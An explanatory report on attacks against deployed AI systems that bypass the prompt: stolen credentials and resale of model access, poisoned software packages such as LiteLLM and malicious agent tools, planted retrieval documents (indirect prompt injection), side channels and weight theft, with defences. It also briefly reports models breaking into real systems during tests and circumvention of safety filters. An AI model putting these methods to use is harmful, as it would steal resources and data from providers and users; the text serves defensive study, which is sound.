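# Attacks on deployed AI systems that bypass the prompt: credentials, supply chains, retrieved data, side channels and hardware

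## The parts of a deployed AI system and where each can be attacked

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software, data and machines that let people use it. An attacker can type a hostile request into it, and much AI security research deals with that. They can also leave the prompt alone and instead steal the key to a paid account, slip malicious code into a package that the developers install, plant a document where the system will look for facts, time the encrypted answers as they cross a network, or corrupt the memory chip that holds the model. Several of these are old attacks on computers, though their effect on an AI system can be new. For example, OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, part of an online guide from a nonprofit that advises developers on software security, describes an intruder who breaks into a database of reference documents and so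 changes how the model behaves.

### One request, from the keyboard to the answer

A hypothetical clinic has built an assistant for its doctors and nurses out of common parts. The assistant runs an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) that the clinic rents from a cloud company and shares with other customers. Hard questions go to a stronger commercial model instead. Because the staff want answers with sources, the assistant searches public treatment guidelines and the clinic's internal documents.

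A nurse asks an AI system what dose of a blood thinner suits a patient with weak kidneys. The application, which is the program behind the chat window, checks the nurse's login and puts the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) before the question. It then searches the retrieval index for related passages and gives them to the model with the question, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The index typically stores each passage as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can match a question with a passage that uses different words.

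Storing text as vectors does not keep it safe, even though the vectors look like gibberish to a person. OWASP cites research that recovered about 50–70% of the words in sentences from their vectors and, in the best case, reconstructed 92% of short inputs exactly. Anyone who copies the clinic's index may therefore have copied much of its documents' text. If the assistant also keeps notes from earlier sessions (its stored memory), the application adds the relevant notes too. The model receives all of this as one run of text.

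A gateway then picks the model. Gateways route an application's requests to several model providers and hold the keys. The clinic's developers took their gateway, a library, from an outside project. For a hard question, it attaches the commercial provider's API key and sends the text over the internet. The key is a credential, a secret that proves a program or person may use a service. The provider bills the account the key belongs to, no matter who uses it.

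Otherwise the text goes to the clinic's own inference server, the program that runs the open-weight model. The server splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The GPU holds the weights in its memory and uses them to compute the answer one token at a time. The nurse's question is encrypted on the network, but OWASP points out that the input is unencrypted while the model processes it. The server may keep intermediate results from earlier prompts in a prefix cache to save work. Partway through the answer, the model can output a tool call, for example to a drug-interaction checker. The application then runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The server streams the answer, sending it piece by piece as the model generates it.

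### The input channel and its boundary

Users and calling programs send requests to the model through the input channel. For the clinic, this is the chat window and the programming interface behind it. Prompt-level defences work on the text going into or out of the model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, put an input filter in front of it, or check its answers with an output filter.

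All of these defences depend on something being wrong with the text. A thief who uses the clinic's key to translate a novel sends innocent text, but the clinic is billed for it. Packet sizes, the origin of a software library and the state of a memory chip never appear in the text. Text can also go unchecked if the developers filter the nurse's question before the application adds the retrieved passages. Refusal training has its effect through the model's weights, so someone with write access to them can remove that defence before any prompt arrives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers who use fine-tuning, a round of further training, to strip out a model's refusals.

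A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. When a user types one, it goes through the input channel, so it counts as a prompt attack. An altered image shown to a camera also counts, even if the attacker is standing in the street, because the camera is that model's input channel. Vassilev and colleagues recount cases in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

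A planted document is harder to classify. Suppose someone edits a public guideline page that the clinic's index draws on, adding a false dose or a hidden instruction. The model then receives that text along with the nurse's question. A hidden instruction can work because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues liken this flaw to SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. By that reasoning, a planted document is another prompt.

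However, the attacker never uses the chat window, needs no account at the clinic, and reaches the model by a data route that doesn't involve the nurse. The clinic can help protect that route by controlling who may write to its sources and which outside pages it indexes. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* argues that a retrieval repository needs the same protection as training data because both control the model's behaviour. That seems reason enough to count planted documents among the attacks that bypass the prompt, even though a filter placed after retrieval may catch some of them.

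### Six positions for an attacker

What attackers can do depends largely on which parts of the system they can access. Security engineers sort the possible damage into losses of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes data or behaviour) and availability (the system stops serving its users).

**An attacker with a stolen credential** can do whatever the credential allows. A thief with the commercial provider's key can spend the clinic's money and use up its quota until the assistant stops answering hard questions, which is a loss of availability. A stolen key to the document store puts confidentiality at risk. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems in *ATLAS* (2026), whose entry on stolen accounts also covers credentials that give write access to models and data. Those credentials put integrity at risk too.

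**A supplier** is anyone who makes, or has tampered with, something the clinic installs: the gateway library, the inference server, the model file or a tool. An attack by a supplier first compromises integrity, because the clinic is no longer running what it believes it is running. Malicious code in the gateway would be especially bad. It would also compromise confidentiality, because the gateway holds the keys and handles the questions, and it could shut the service down.

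**An attacker who writes content that the system will read** may be a stranger with a web page or a colleague with access to the shared drive. The attack usually damages integrity, by causing the system to give a wrong answer that cites a respectable source. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks of this type on availability and on privacy, such as a planted instruction that gets the model to pass a user's information to a third party.

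**A network observer**, such as whoever runs the clinic's Wi-Fi, cannot read encrypted traffic but can record the size and timing of every packet. Streaming makes these records more informative because packets leave as the model writes. Packet size and timing are side channels, which are by-products of a computation that leak information. Power use and electromagnetic emissions are others. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) collects three papers on the subject and reports that in one of them, researchers learned about the content of messages from the timing of encrypted traffic between a user and a remote model. An observer who only listens threatens confidentiality alone, because they don't alter the traffic.

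**A co-tenant** is another customer whose work runs on the same server, processor or serving system. The cloud company keeps its customers' data apart, but they share circuits, and one customer can sometimes work out what another is doing from how long operations take. For example, an AI accelerator that Intel builds into some of its processors powers down to save energy. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting timing differences can reveal properties of a model's training data, including whether a given record was in it. The leak comes from the power-saving design, not a bug. Co-tenants mostly threaten confidentiality, but one who can flip bits in neighbouring memory (the Rowhammer technique) could change the clinic's model, and one who hogs the GPU can slow it down.

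**Whoever controls the hardware** has the strongest position. This may be the cloud company, one of its technicians, an intruder who has taken over the host machine or, for a model on a phone, the person holding the phone. If the chips have no special protection, such an attacker can read the text while it is being processed, swap the weights or switch the machine off, so all three properties are at risk.

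The risk from weight theft also differs between the clinic's two models. OWASP treats the theft of weights as a threat partly because a thief can experiment on the copy, without the live service's rate limits and monitoring, until an attack works. It makes an exception for public models, whose weights are already available. The clinic therefore doesn't need to keep the weights of its open-weight model secret, but attackers can download an identical copy and test attacks on it from the start.

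### How the standard taxonomies classify these routes

Three bodies of guidance cover parts of this subject, for different purposes. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current edition of the NIST guidance, published in March 2025, for the research field of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal (to harm availability, integrity or privacy, or to enable misuse) and by what the attacker controls: training data, the model, the resources the model reads at run time, or only the queries.

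MITRE's ATLAS catalogue follows the stages of an intrusion, with sixteen tactics such as reconnaissance, credential access and exfiltration. It rates techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, and that a recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

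OWASP publishes short ranked lists and a longer guide, the AI Exchange, cited earlier. The threat chapters in OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* cover input threats, development-time threats and conventional threats at run time.

| Route | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | MITRE (ATLAS) | OWASP (AI Exchange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | No entry in the index | Valid Accounts (Realized) | Generic security threats |
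| Malicious software package | Acknowledged, but outside the field | Supply chain: AI Software (Realized) | Development-time: supply chain |
| Tampered model file | Model poisoning | Supply chain: Model (Realized) | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Planted document | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection and RAG Poisoning (both Demonstrated) | Augmentation data manipulation or indirect prompt injection |

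NIST and MITRE treat stolen keys and malicious packages differently because their scopes differ. Vassilev and colleagues call ordinary supply-chain risks critical, but they concentrate on attacks that exploit the statistical side of machine learning, which a malicious package doesn't need to do. That is a reasonable way to limit a research field, but a clinic planning its defences from the NIST index alone would find nothing under stolen keys, which MITRE gives its highest rating.

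Vassilev and colleagues, MITRE and OWASP disagree more fundamentally about how to classify planted documents. Vassilev and colleagues class them by how they act on the model, as a form of prompt injection. MITRE has one entry for hostile instructions that arrive "via a separate data channel" and another for RAG poisoning, which also covers false documents that contain no instructions. OWASP classifies them by how the text got there. It treats a break-in at the document store as manipulation of augmentation data (its term for whatever the application adds to a prompt), and usually treats hostile text in the current session as prompt injection.

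The classification of side channels and hardware faults is the least settled. Vassilev and colleagues discuss electromagnetic side channels and Rowhammer under model extraction, as ways to copy a model. OWASP lists response times, power use and emissions under leaks of the live model, but notes that they can also reveal what type of data the model processes. Neither heading quite fits a network observer who wants the nurse's question rather than the model. OWASP's separate entry on input data leaks is closer, but the attack OWASP names there is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the traffic itself.

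OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, drawing on thousands of real incidents. The trade publication SC Media reported that prompt injection is still first, with supply-chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. None of the ten headings names credentials, side channels or hardware, although the charges a thief runs up with stolen credentials could probably go under unbounded consumption, which is sixth. A ranking based on incidents will also tend to miss passive eavesdropping, because it leaves victims with nothing to report. Since December 2025, OWASP has kept a separate list for systems that act on their own. Its risks include privilege abuse and memory poisoning, according to *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a guide from the security company CyberSaint.

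## Stolen credentials: access to models, data and weights

A thief with the clinic's API key doesn't have to break into the commercial provider or trick the model, and may know very little about AI. Often the thief just wants free use of an expensive model. But stolen credentials can also give access to stored conversations, business records and, at the companies that build the models, the weights.

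### How keys leak and what they open

Developers sometimes leave keys in published code, where attackers' search programs find them. Malware on a developer's laptop can copy saved passwords and configuration files. A flaw in a web application can expose any keys on the same machine, even if the application has nothing to do with AI. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes attackers who used a flaw catalogued in 2021 to get in through an outdated copy of Laravel, a framework for building websites.

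Attackers can use some servers without stealing a key. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, requires no password by default, so anyone can use an Ollama server that its owner connects to the internet without further protection. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), also written for Sysdig, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

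What a thief can do next depends on the credential and on the permissions behind it.

| What the thief has | What it may permit |
|---|---|
| A model provider's API key | Running models at the owner's expense |
| A cloud account key | Running models, switching on new ones, reading stored prompts, turning off logging |
| A key to the document store | Copying documents or, with write access, planting false ones in the retrieval index |
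| An access token for a connected account | Reading or changing records, email or files as if the assistant were doing it |
| The address of an open server | Running its model and using any tools connected to it |

On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models, the standard audit log records that someone called a model but omits the prompt. Customers can turn on fuller logging, which saves prompts and answers in their own cloud account. Investigators need those records, but a thief with any key that opens the storage could read them too.

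A stolen key passes the login check because it is genuine, and the prompts that follow are often too ordinary for a filter to stop. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes a stolen account used by someone at a Russian university, where sanctions and company restrictions had cut off legal access. The prompts concerned a student project to build a chatbot that would look up timetables and grades, and a good filter would have allowed them.

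### From free use to a resale market

Sysdig's researchers coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for attacks like the one through Laravel. The attackers in that case used a script that could check keys for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock, without requesting real answers. On Bedrock, the script sent a request that was bound to fail, because the type of error showed whether the key could run the model. It also checked whether the account was saving prompts. Brucato found signs of a reverse proxy, which passes customers' requests to a pool of accounts without revealing the keys, and concluded that the attackers meant to sell access.

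Four months later, the thieves were now enabling models that the account owners had never turned on, and some deleted the settings that saved prompts. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11, 2024. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were role-play. That figure probably best describes the careless thieves, since Sysdig could read prompts only from those who hadn't checked for logging.

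*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes a three-part chain that was selling access to AI models by the end of 2025. Bots scanned the internet for exposed AI servers. Other machines tested the servers the bots had found, typically two to eight hours after public scanning activity. A marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram then sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

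By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a group that Cohen and Fogel consider separate from the marketplace. It was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other tools. The sessions were also only attempts on decoys, so they show that an exposed server will attract visitors quickly, but not how many real owners lost money or how much the marketplace sold.

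In 2026 researchers also caught people running hacking tools on other people's models. Clark reports that on June 12 someone connected an automated attack program to an exposed Ollama server. The model identified software, matched it to known flaws and chose the next step, and ordinary code carried it out. Every target was on a private practice network, and the developer kept rewriting the program between runs. Clark allows that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, even if using the server without permission was not legitimate.

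Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, recorded an attempt that went further. Someone using an exposed server directed an agent at a well-known French auction site and kept telling it to retry. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Neither of these two cases ended in a known break-in, but they show that the owner of an exposed server could end up not only paying for the computing but also having their machine used to attack somebody else.

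### What a stolen key costs

The best-known figure for LLMjacking is a loss of $46,000 a day. Brucato calculated it from the price of Claude 2 and Bedrock's default quota:

500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole quota every minute in all four regions, that input and output are equal in volume, and that nobody notices for a day. It gives an upper limit, not the amount of an actual victim's bill. Sysdig later raised the estimate to more than $100,000 for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

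Krebs on Security (2024), a journalist's site about computer crime, and the trade publication MSSP Alert both repeated Sysdig's $46,000 figure, including the condition that the attack go undiscovered. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote that Sysdig had "observed" costs climbing toward $100,000 a day on victims' accounts, although Sysdig had estimated those costs. All three reports rely on Sysdig's calculations, so they add no evidence for the figures.

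The same calculation with newer prices gives a similar maximum cost. Prices vary a lot between models, so this example uses Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at its launch in November 2025. Brucato's full quota is 2.88 billion tokens a day. With equal input and output, the average price is $15 per million tokens, and using the full quota costs $43,200 a day. However, chat programs usually resend the earlier conversation with every new message, so most tokens tend to be input. If 90% of the tokens are input, the average price falls to $7 per million and the daily cost to $20,160.

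The July 2024 burst provides a rougher check against real traffic. If each of the 61,000 requests had 4,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens (these sizes are guesses), the three hours would have cost $1,830 at the same prices. A full day at that pace would cost $14,640, about a third of the ceiling but still a large bill for a clinic.

The seller receives $400–600 for usage worth $1,000 at list price, and nearly all of it is profit because someone else pays for the model. The owner of an exposed server gets no per-token bill. Instead, the unauthorized use slows the service and increases the load on rented or owned hardware, which is easier to overlook.

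Nearly all the numbers in this account come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they measure. Their records of what attackers did on a decoy or monitored account seem trustworthy, because they describe particular sessions in detail. Their claims about how fast the problem is growing deserve more caution. For example, the tenfold rise in requests that Sysdig reported for July 2024 comes from accounts it was monitoring, and two bursts made up most of those requests.

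Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 adds evidence from outside that circle, though Microsoft, as the plaintiff, is not neutral. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts with AI services and resold the access. Some members wrote tools for abusing the services, others supplied the tools at various prices, and the end users mostly made sexual images, many of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In the amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one of them controlled stolen keys to Azure, its cloud service.

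Storm-2139 needed more than keys, because Microsoft's safeguards would normally block such images. Its members also sold tools and instructions for getting around those safeguards. Prompt-level defences therefore mattered in this case, unlike in the Russian student's.

### Connected accounts: Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to other services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each company authorises the connection once, and Drift then stores an access token (a credential that lets one program use another on the company's behalf) so nobody has to log in again. Salesloft, which makes Drift, therefore held working credentials to many companies' systems.

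The attackers first had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record's news report *Salesloft*. They later reached the cloud environment of the Drift chatbot and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18. Google knew of at least 700 victims. One of them, the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple, said the intruders had seen customers' government IDs and social insurance numbers.

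The attackers then searched the stolen records for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. People sometimes paste passwords into support tickets. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also stole tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

The requests came with valid tokens from an application the customers had approved, so the attackers did not have to send the chatbot a hostile message or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack told Krebs on Security that such attacks often go undetected because the intruder stays within the access the user already has.

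A person who holds a credential legitimately can also share it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to only a small group of companies. Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group guessed the model's location from details that hackers had taken from Mercor, which supplies AI training data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor theft to a compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway library.

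Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and told CBS News that it had found no breach beyond the contractor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The demonstration is fairly convincing evidence that the group had access, but how the group got it is less certain. The members reportedly kept to simple jobs, such as making websites, to avoid being noticed by Anthropic, so the filters again had nothing to block.

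### Stealing the weights

The forum members could use Mythos, but nothing in the reports suggests that they had a copy of its weights. A provider can cut off a user by cancelling their key, but it can't do this to someone running a stolen copy of the weights.

The standard work on preventing the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. One group is stolen credentials. Others include running unauthorised code, defeating or bypassing access controls, getting into the building, tampering with suppliers, bribing or threatening staff, and attacks specific to AI systems. Even perfect password protection is therefore not enough, because a disgruntled employee could still take the weights.

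Nevo and colleagues then define five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably be able to stop. They describe these attackers by rough limits on the people, time and money they have.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional who takes opportunities as they come | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
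| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For each level, the RAND team proposes measures such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and cutting the number of people who can access them. In 2024 the team judged that laboratories could not yet reach level 5, and thought that a laboratory would need help from national security agencies to do so.

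Laboratories have adopted parts of this scheme as targets. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends protection of around RAND's level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and around level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic was applying its ASL-3 protections to its strongest model. It said they were designed to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers, which would correspond roughly to level 3. Neither company's statement is an outside test of whether the defences work.

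In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "a failure of operational security" after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. That failure concerned what a model could reach from inside a test, so it is little evidence of whether a thief could reach the weights.

In October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers hadn't reached source code, weights or customers' conversations. If so, the separation RAND advises between office systems and weights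 held. But the Drift thieves searched business records for keys to other systems, and office chat is a likely place to find some.

### Which defences help

Nobody in these cases ran a controlled trial of a defence, but the incidents give some idea of how each would have done.

Narrow permissions have the best record of limiting what thieves can do with stolen credentials. The Drift thieves could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, which Larsen and colleagues describe as a very small number. The thieves on Bedrock, by contrast, had keys that could enable new models and delete logging settings. An application that only needs answers from one model needs neither permission.

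*LLMjacking*, Sysdig's review of the first two years (Morin, 2026), also recommends credentials that expire sooner. This works well when a key has sat forgotten in public code for months. It would have done less for Drift's customers, because services such as Drift often also hold a refresh token, which obtains a new access token whenever the old one expires. A thief who has both can keep their access. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both types on August 20, twelve days after the theft began.

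Secret scanners search code and documents for text that looks like a key. They are cheap, and a developer can run one before publishing anything. Attackers can use the same technique. Google advised Drift's customers to search their own Salesforce records for secrets, and the attackers had already run much the same search on the stolen copies. Scanning doesn't stop malware from stealing a key from a laptop where it is legitimately stored.

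A spending limit caps the bill only if the service stops at the limit instead of just sending an email. If it does stop, a thief who uses up the month's allowance on a Saturday leaves the clinic's nurses without the stronger model on Monday. Separate keys and limits for each application would contain the damage. The clinic's own server has no bill to cap, so the first step there is to require a login and keep the server off the public internet.

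Monitoring should catch crude cases, such as the 61,000 stolen requests made in three hours on accounts that Sysdig watched, which normally saw hundreds a day. But attackers were using Amazon's new way to call models within 30 days of its introduction, and detection rules written for the old calls didn't cover it. A thief who makes a few ordinary requests a day may never stand out, and most owners of exposed servers aren't monitoring for theft.

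Limits on outgoing data suit weights especially well because weights are so large. Anthropic described such limits among its protections in 2025. Copying a hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives defenders time to notice. A service that streams answers to many users needs a higher limit, and no network limit stops someone from physically removing a disk. Such limits also do little to protect ordinary records, which are small. They wouldn't have helped in the Drift case, because the data left from Salesforce's servers and never crossed the victims' networks.

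## Compromised software packages and agent tools

The clinic's developers keep their keys in a gateway that they downloaded as a package, a bundle of code that other programs can install and use. Each time they update it, they trust its publishers again. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway library linked to the Mercor theft, under its real name.

### How a package reaches a running system

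Python developers get much of their outside code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public site. The packages they choose are direct dependencies. These usually need other packages, called indirect dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically and which the developers may never have heard of. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names several AI frameworks, including CrewAI and DSPy, that could bring in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency.

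Often no one installs the packages by hand. Whenever someone changes the code, a build pipeline (a series of automatic jobs) fetches the packages, tests the application and publishes the result. If the developers haven't specified a version, the pipeline normally takes the newest one, so a new package release can reach a working system within minutes.

A package's maintainers usually have their own pipeline, which needs a credential to publish on PyPI. Traditionally this was an API token that worked until someone revoked it. Anyone who stole the token could publish a new version under the name users already trusted.

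Code in a package may run during installation or when an application loads the package. A Python package can also add a start-up file containing code that runs every time Python starts, even if the application never uses the package.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, gives applications a single way to call more than 100 language models. The attack on it began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Scanners make dangerous targets because they need to read nearly everything in the systems they check, including configuration files and secrets (Trend Micro, 2026).

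In late February someone exploited a badly configured automatic job in Trivy's GitHub project and stole an access token. Aqua began replacing its credentials on March 1 but took a few days to finish. Aqua said that an intruder whose token still worked could have copied the new credentials during those days (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026). On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

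LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the pipeline always installed the newest Trivy, without checking the file against a known fingerprint. The scanner shared an environment with the jobs that published LiteLLM, so it could read their stored credentials. LiteLLM's two founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), conclude in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers got the publishing credentials this way. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI without changing its public source code.

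LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the infected part of the package, while 1.82.8 added a start-up file that ran the malware whenever Python started. The malware gathered cloud keys, server logins, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

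A bug in the malware exposed the attack, which would probably have lasted much longer without it. The malware started a new Python process, which read the same start-up file and started another, and so on. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, this used up the memory on the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, who traced the crash to LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) adds that the attackers flooded the public discussion with bot messages and used a maintainer's account to close it.

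### How long it lasted and how much was stolen

Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, a figure that many news reports repeated. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and did not receive the first malware report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

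The download count also supports the longer period. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people and pipelines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, so a little under half of the installations were of the newest version. However, one pipeline can download a package many times a day, so there were far fewer than 119,000 victims.

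An Australian police commander estimated that TeamPCP's whole campaign took "more than half a million credentials" and at least 300 gigabytes of data from more than 1,000 organisations, according to the press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Some reports gave 500,000 as the number of machines infected through LiteLLM, but the police figure counts credentials, not machines, and covers the whole campaign.

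Hudson Rock's *Largest AI supply chain breach of 2026* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 stolen files. The company found records in it from build machines belonging to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) reports "approximately 434,000 potentially exposed" pipelines, but warns that this is not a count of confirmed break-ins. SOCRadar instead treats the 434,000 as files, and Hudson Rock's exact count supports that reading.

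SOCRadar also found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in its version of the data (95%) had lost data before March 24, when the malicious LiteLLM versions first appeared. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. Most of the damage that headlines attribute to LiteLLM therefore seems to have come through the Trivy scanner. The European Union's security team similarly concluded that the European Commission lost about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from an Amazon cloud account through the Trivy stage of the attack.

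Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. If the reports about Claude Mythos are right, details stolen in that compromise later helped outsiders guess where Anthropic had put the model. A compromised scanner at one company would have contributed to unauthorised use of a model at another, three steps away.

### TeamPCP and the arrests

Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, describes a cycle in which the hacking group TeamPCP infects a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from their machines, and uses those credentials to infect the tools they publish. In May, the group ran a contest with a $1,000 prize that scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they had compromised.

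On August 26 Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men aged 21 and 23 in Western Australia. They face 14 charges between them, and police allege both were "principal participants", according to Martin (2026) in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, quoted in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), thought TeamPCP was not especially sophisticated but was quick to use techniques others had published. If that's right, others could do the same. The arrests also don't cancel any stolen keys, and the FBI warns victims in an advisory to expect criminals to use them long after the theft.

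### Why attack a gateway?

An attacker who compromises a gateway can expect to find a key for every model provider it connects to, while compromising an ordinary library might not expose any useful keys. Gateways also connect to outside AI services all day, so some of the attacker's traffic may look normal.

The March malware made little use of being inside a gateway and took any credential it could find, as it would have from inside any popular package. The October malware also took many kinds of credentials, but some of its targets were specific to AI. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), it tried to extract providers' credentials and model settings from the gateway's database, and it looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*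 (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models they could run, the usual first step in LLMjacking.

### Tools, skills and invented packages

AI agents create new ways for malicious code to enter a system, because they install software, follow instructions that come with their tools and often have broad access to a developer's files.

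A tool can turn malicious after its users have approved it. *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (Koi Security, 2025) describes an MCP server that let agents send email through the email service Postmark, which had nothing to do with the server. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next sent the publisher a copy of every message, hidden from anyone who checked the outgoing email. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week but had to guess how many organisations were using the server.

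Agents can also load skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular job. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, a public marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, and classed 341 of them (12%) as malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign, so the figure is better evidence of how easily one attacker could flood the marketplace than of how many attackers there were. Many of the malicious skills included instructions for users to install an extra program, which was malware. A text filter might catch an instruction like that, but it would have had nothing to flag in the Postmark tool, whose hidden copy was in ordinary code.

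Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of the invented names and wait for someone to install it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the packages in that code, 19.7% did not exist, with averages of at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then reran a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could find out in advance which names are worth registering.

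Those models are old, and current ones probably have lower rates, but people do install packages whose names a model invented. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered a harmless package under one such name, "huggingface-cli", and reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) that it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

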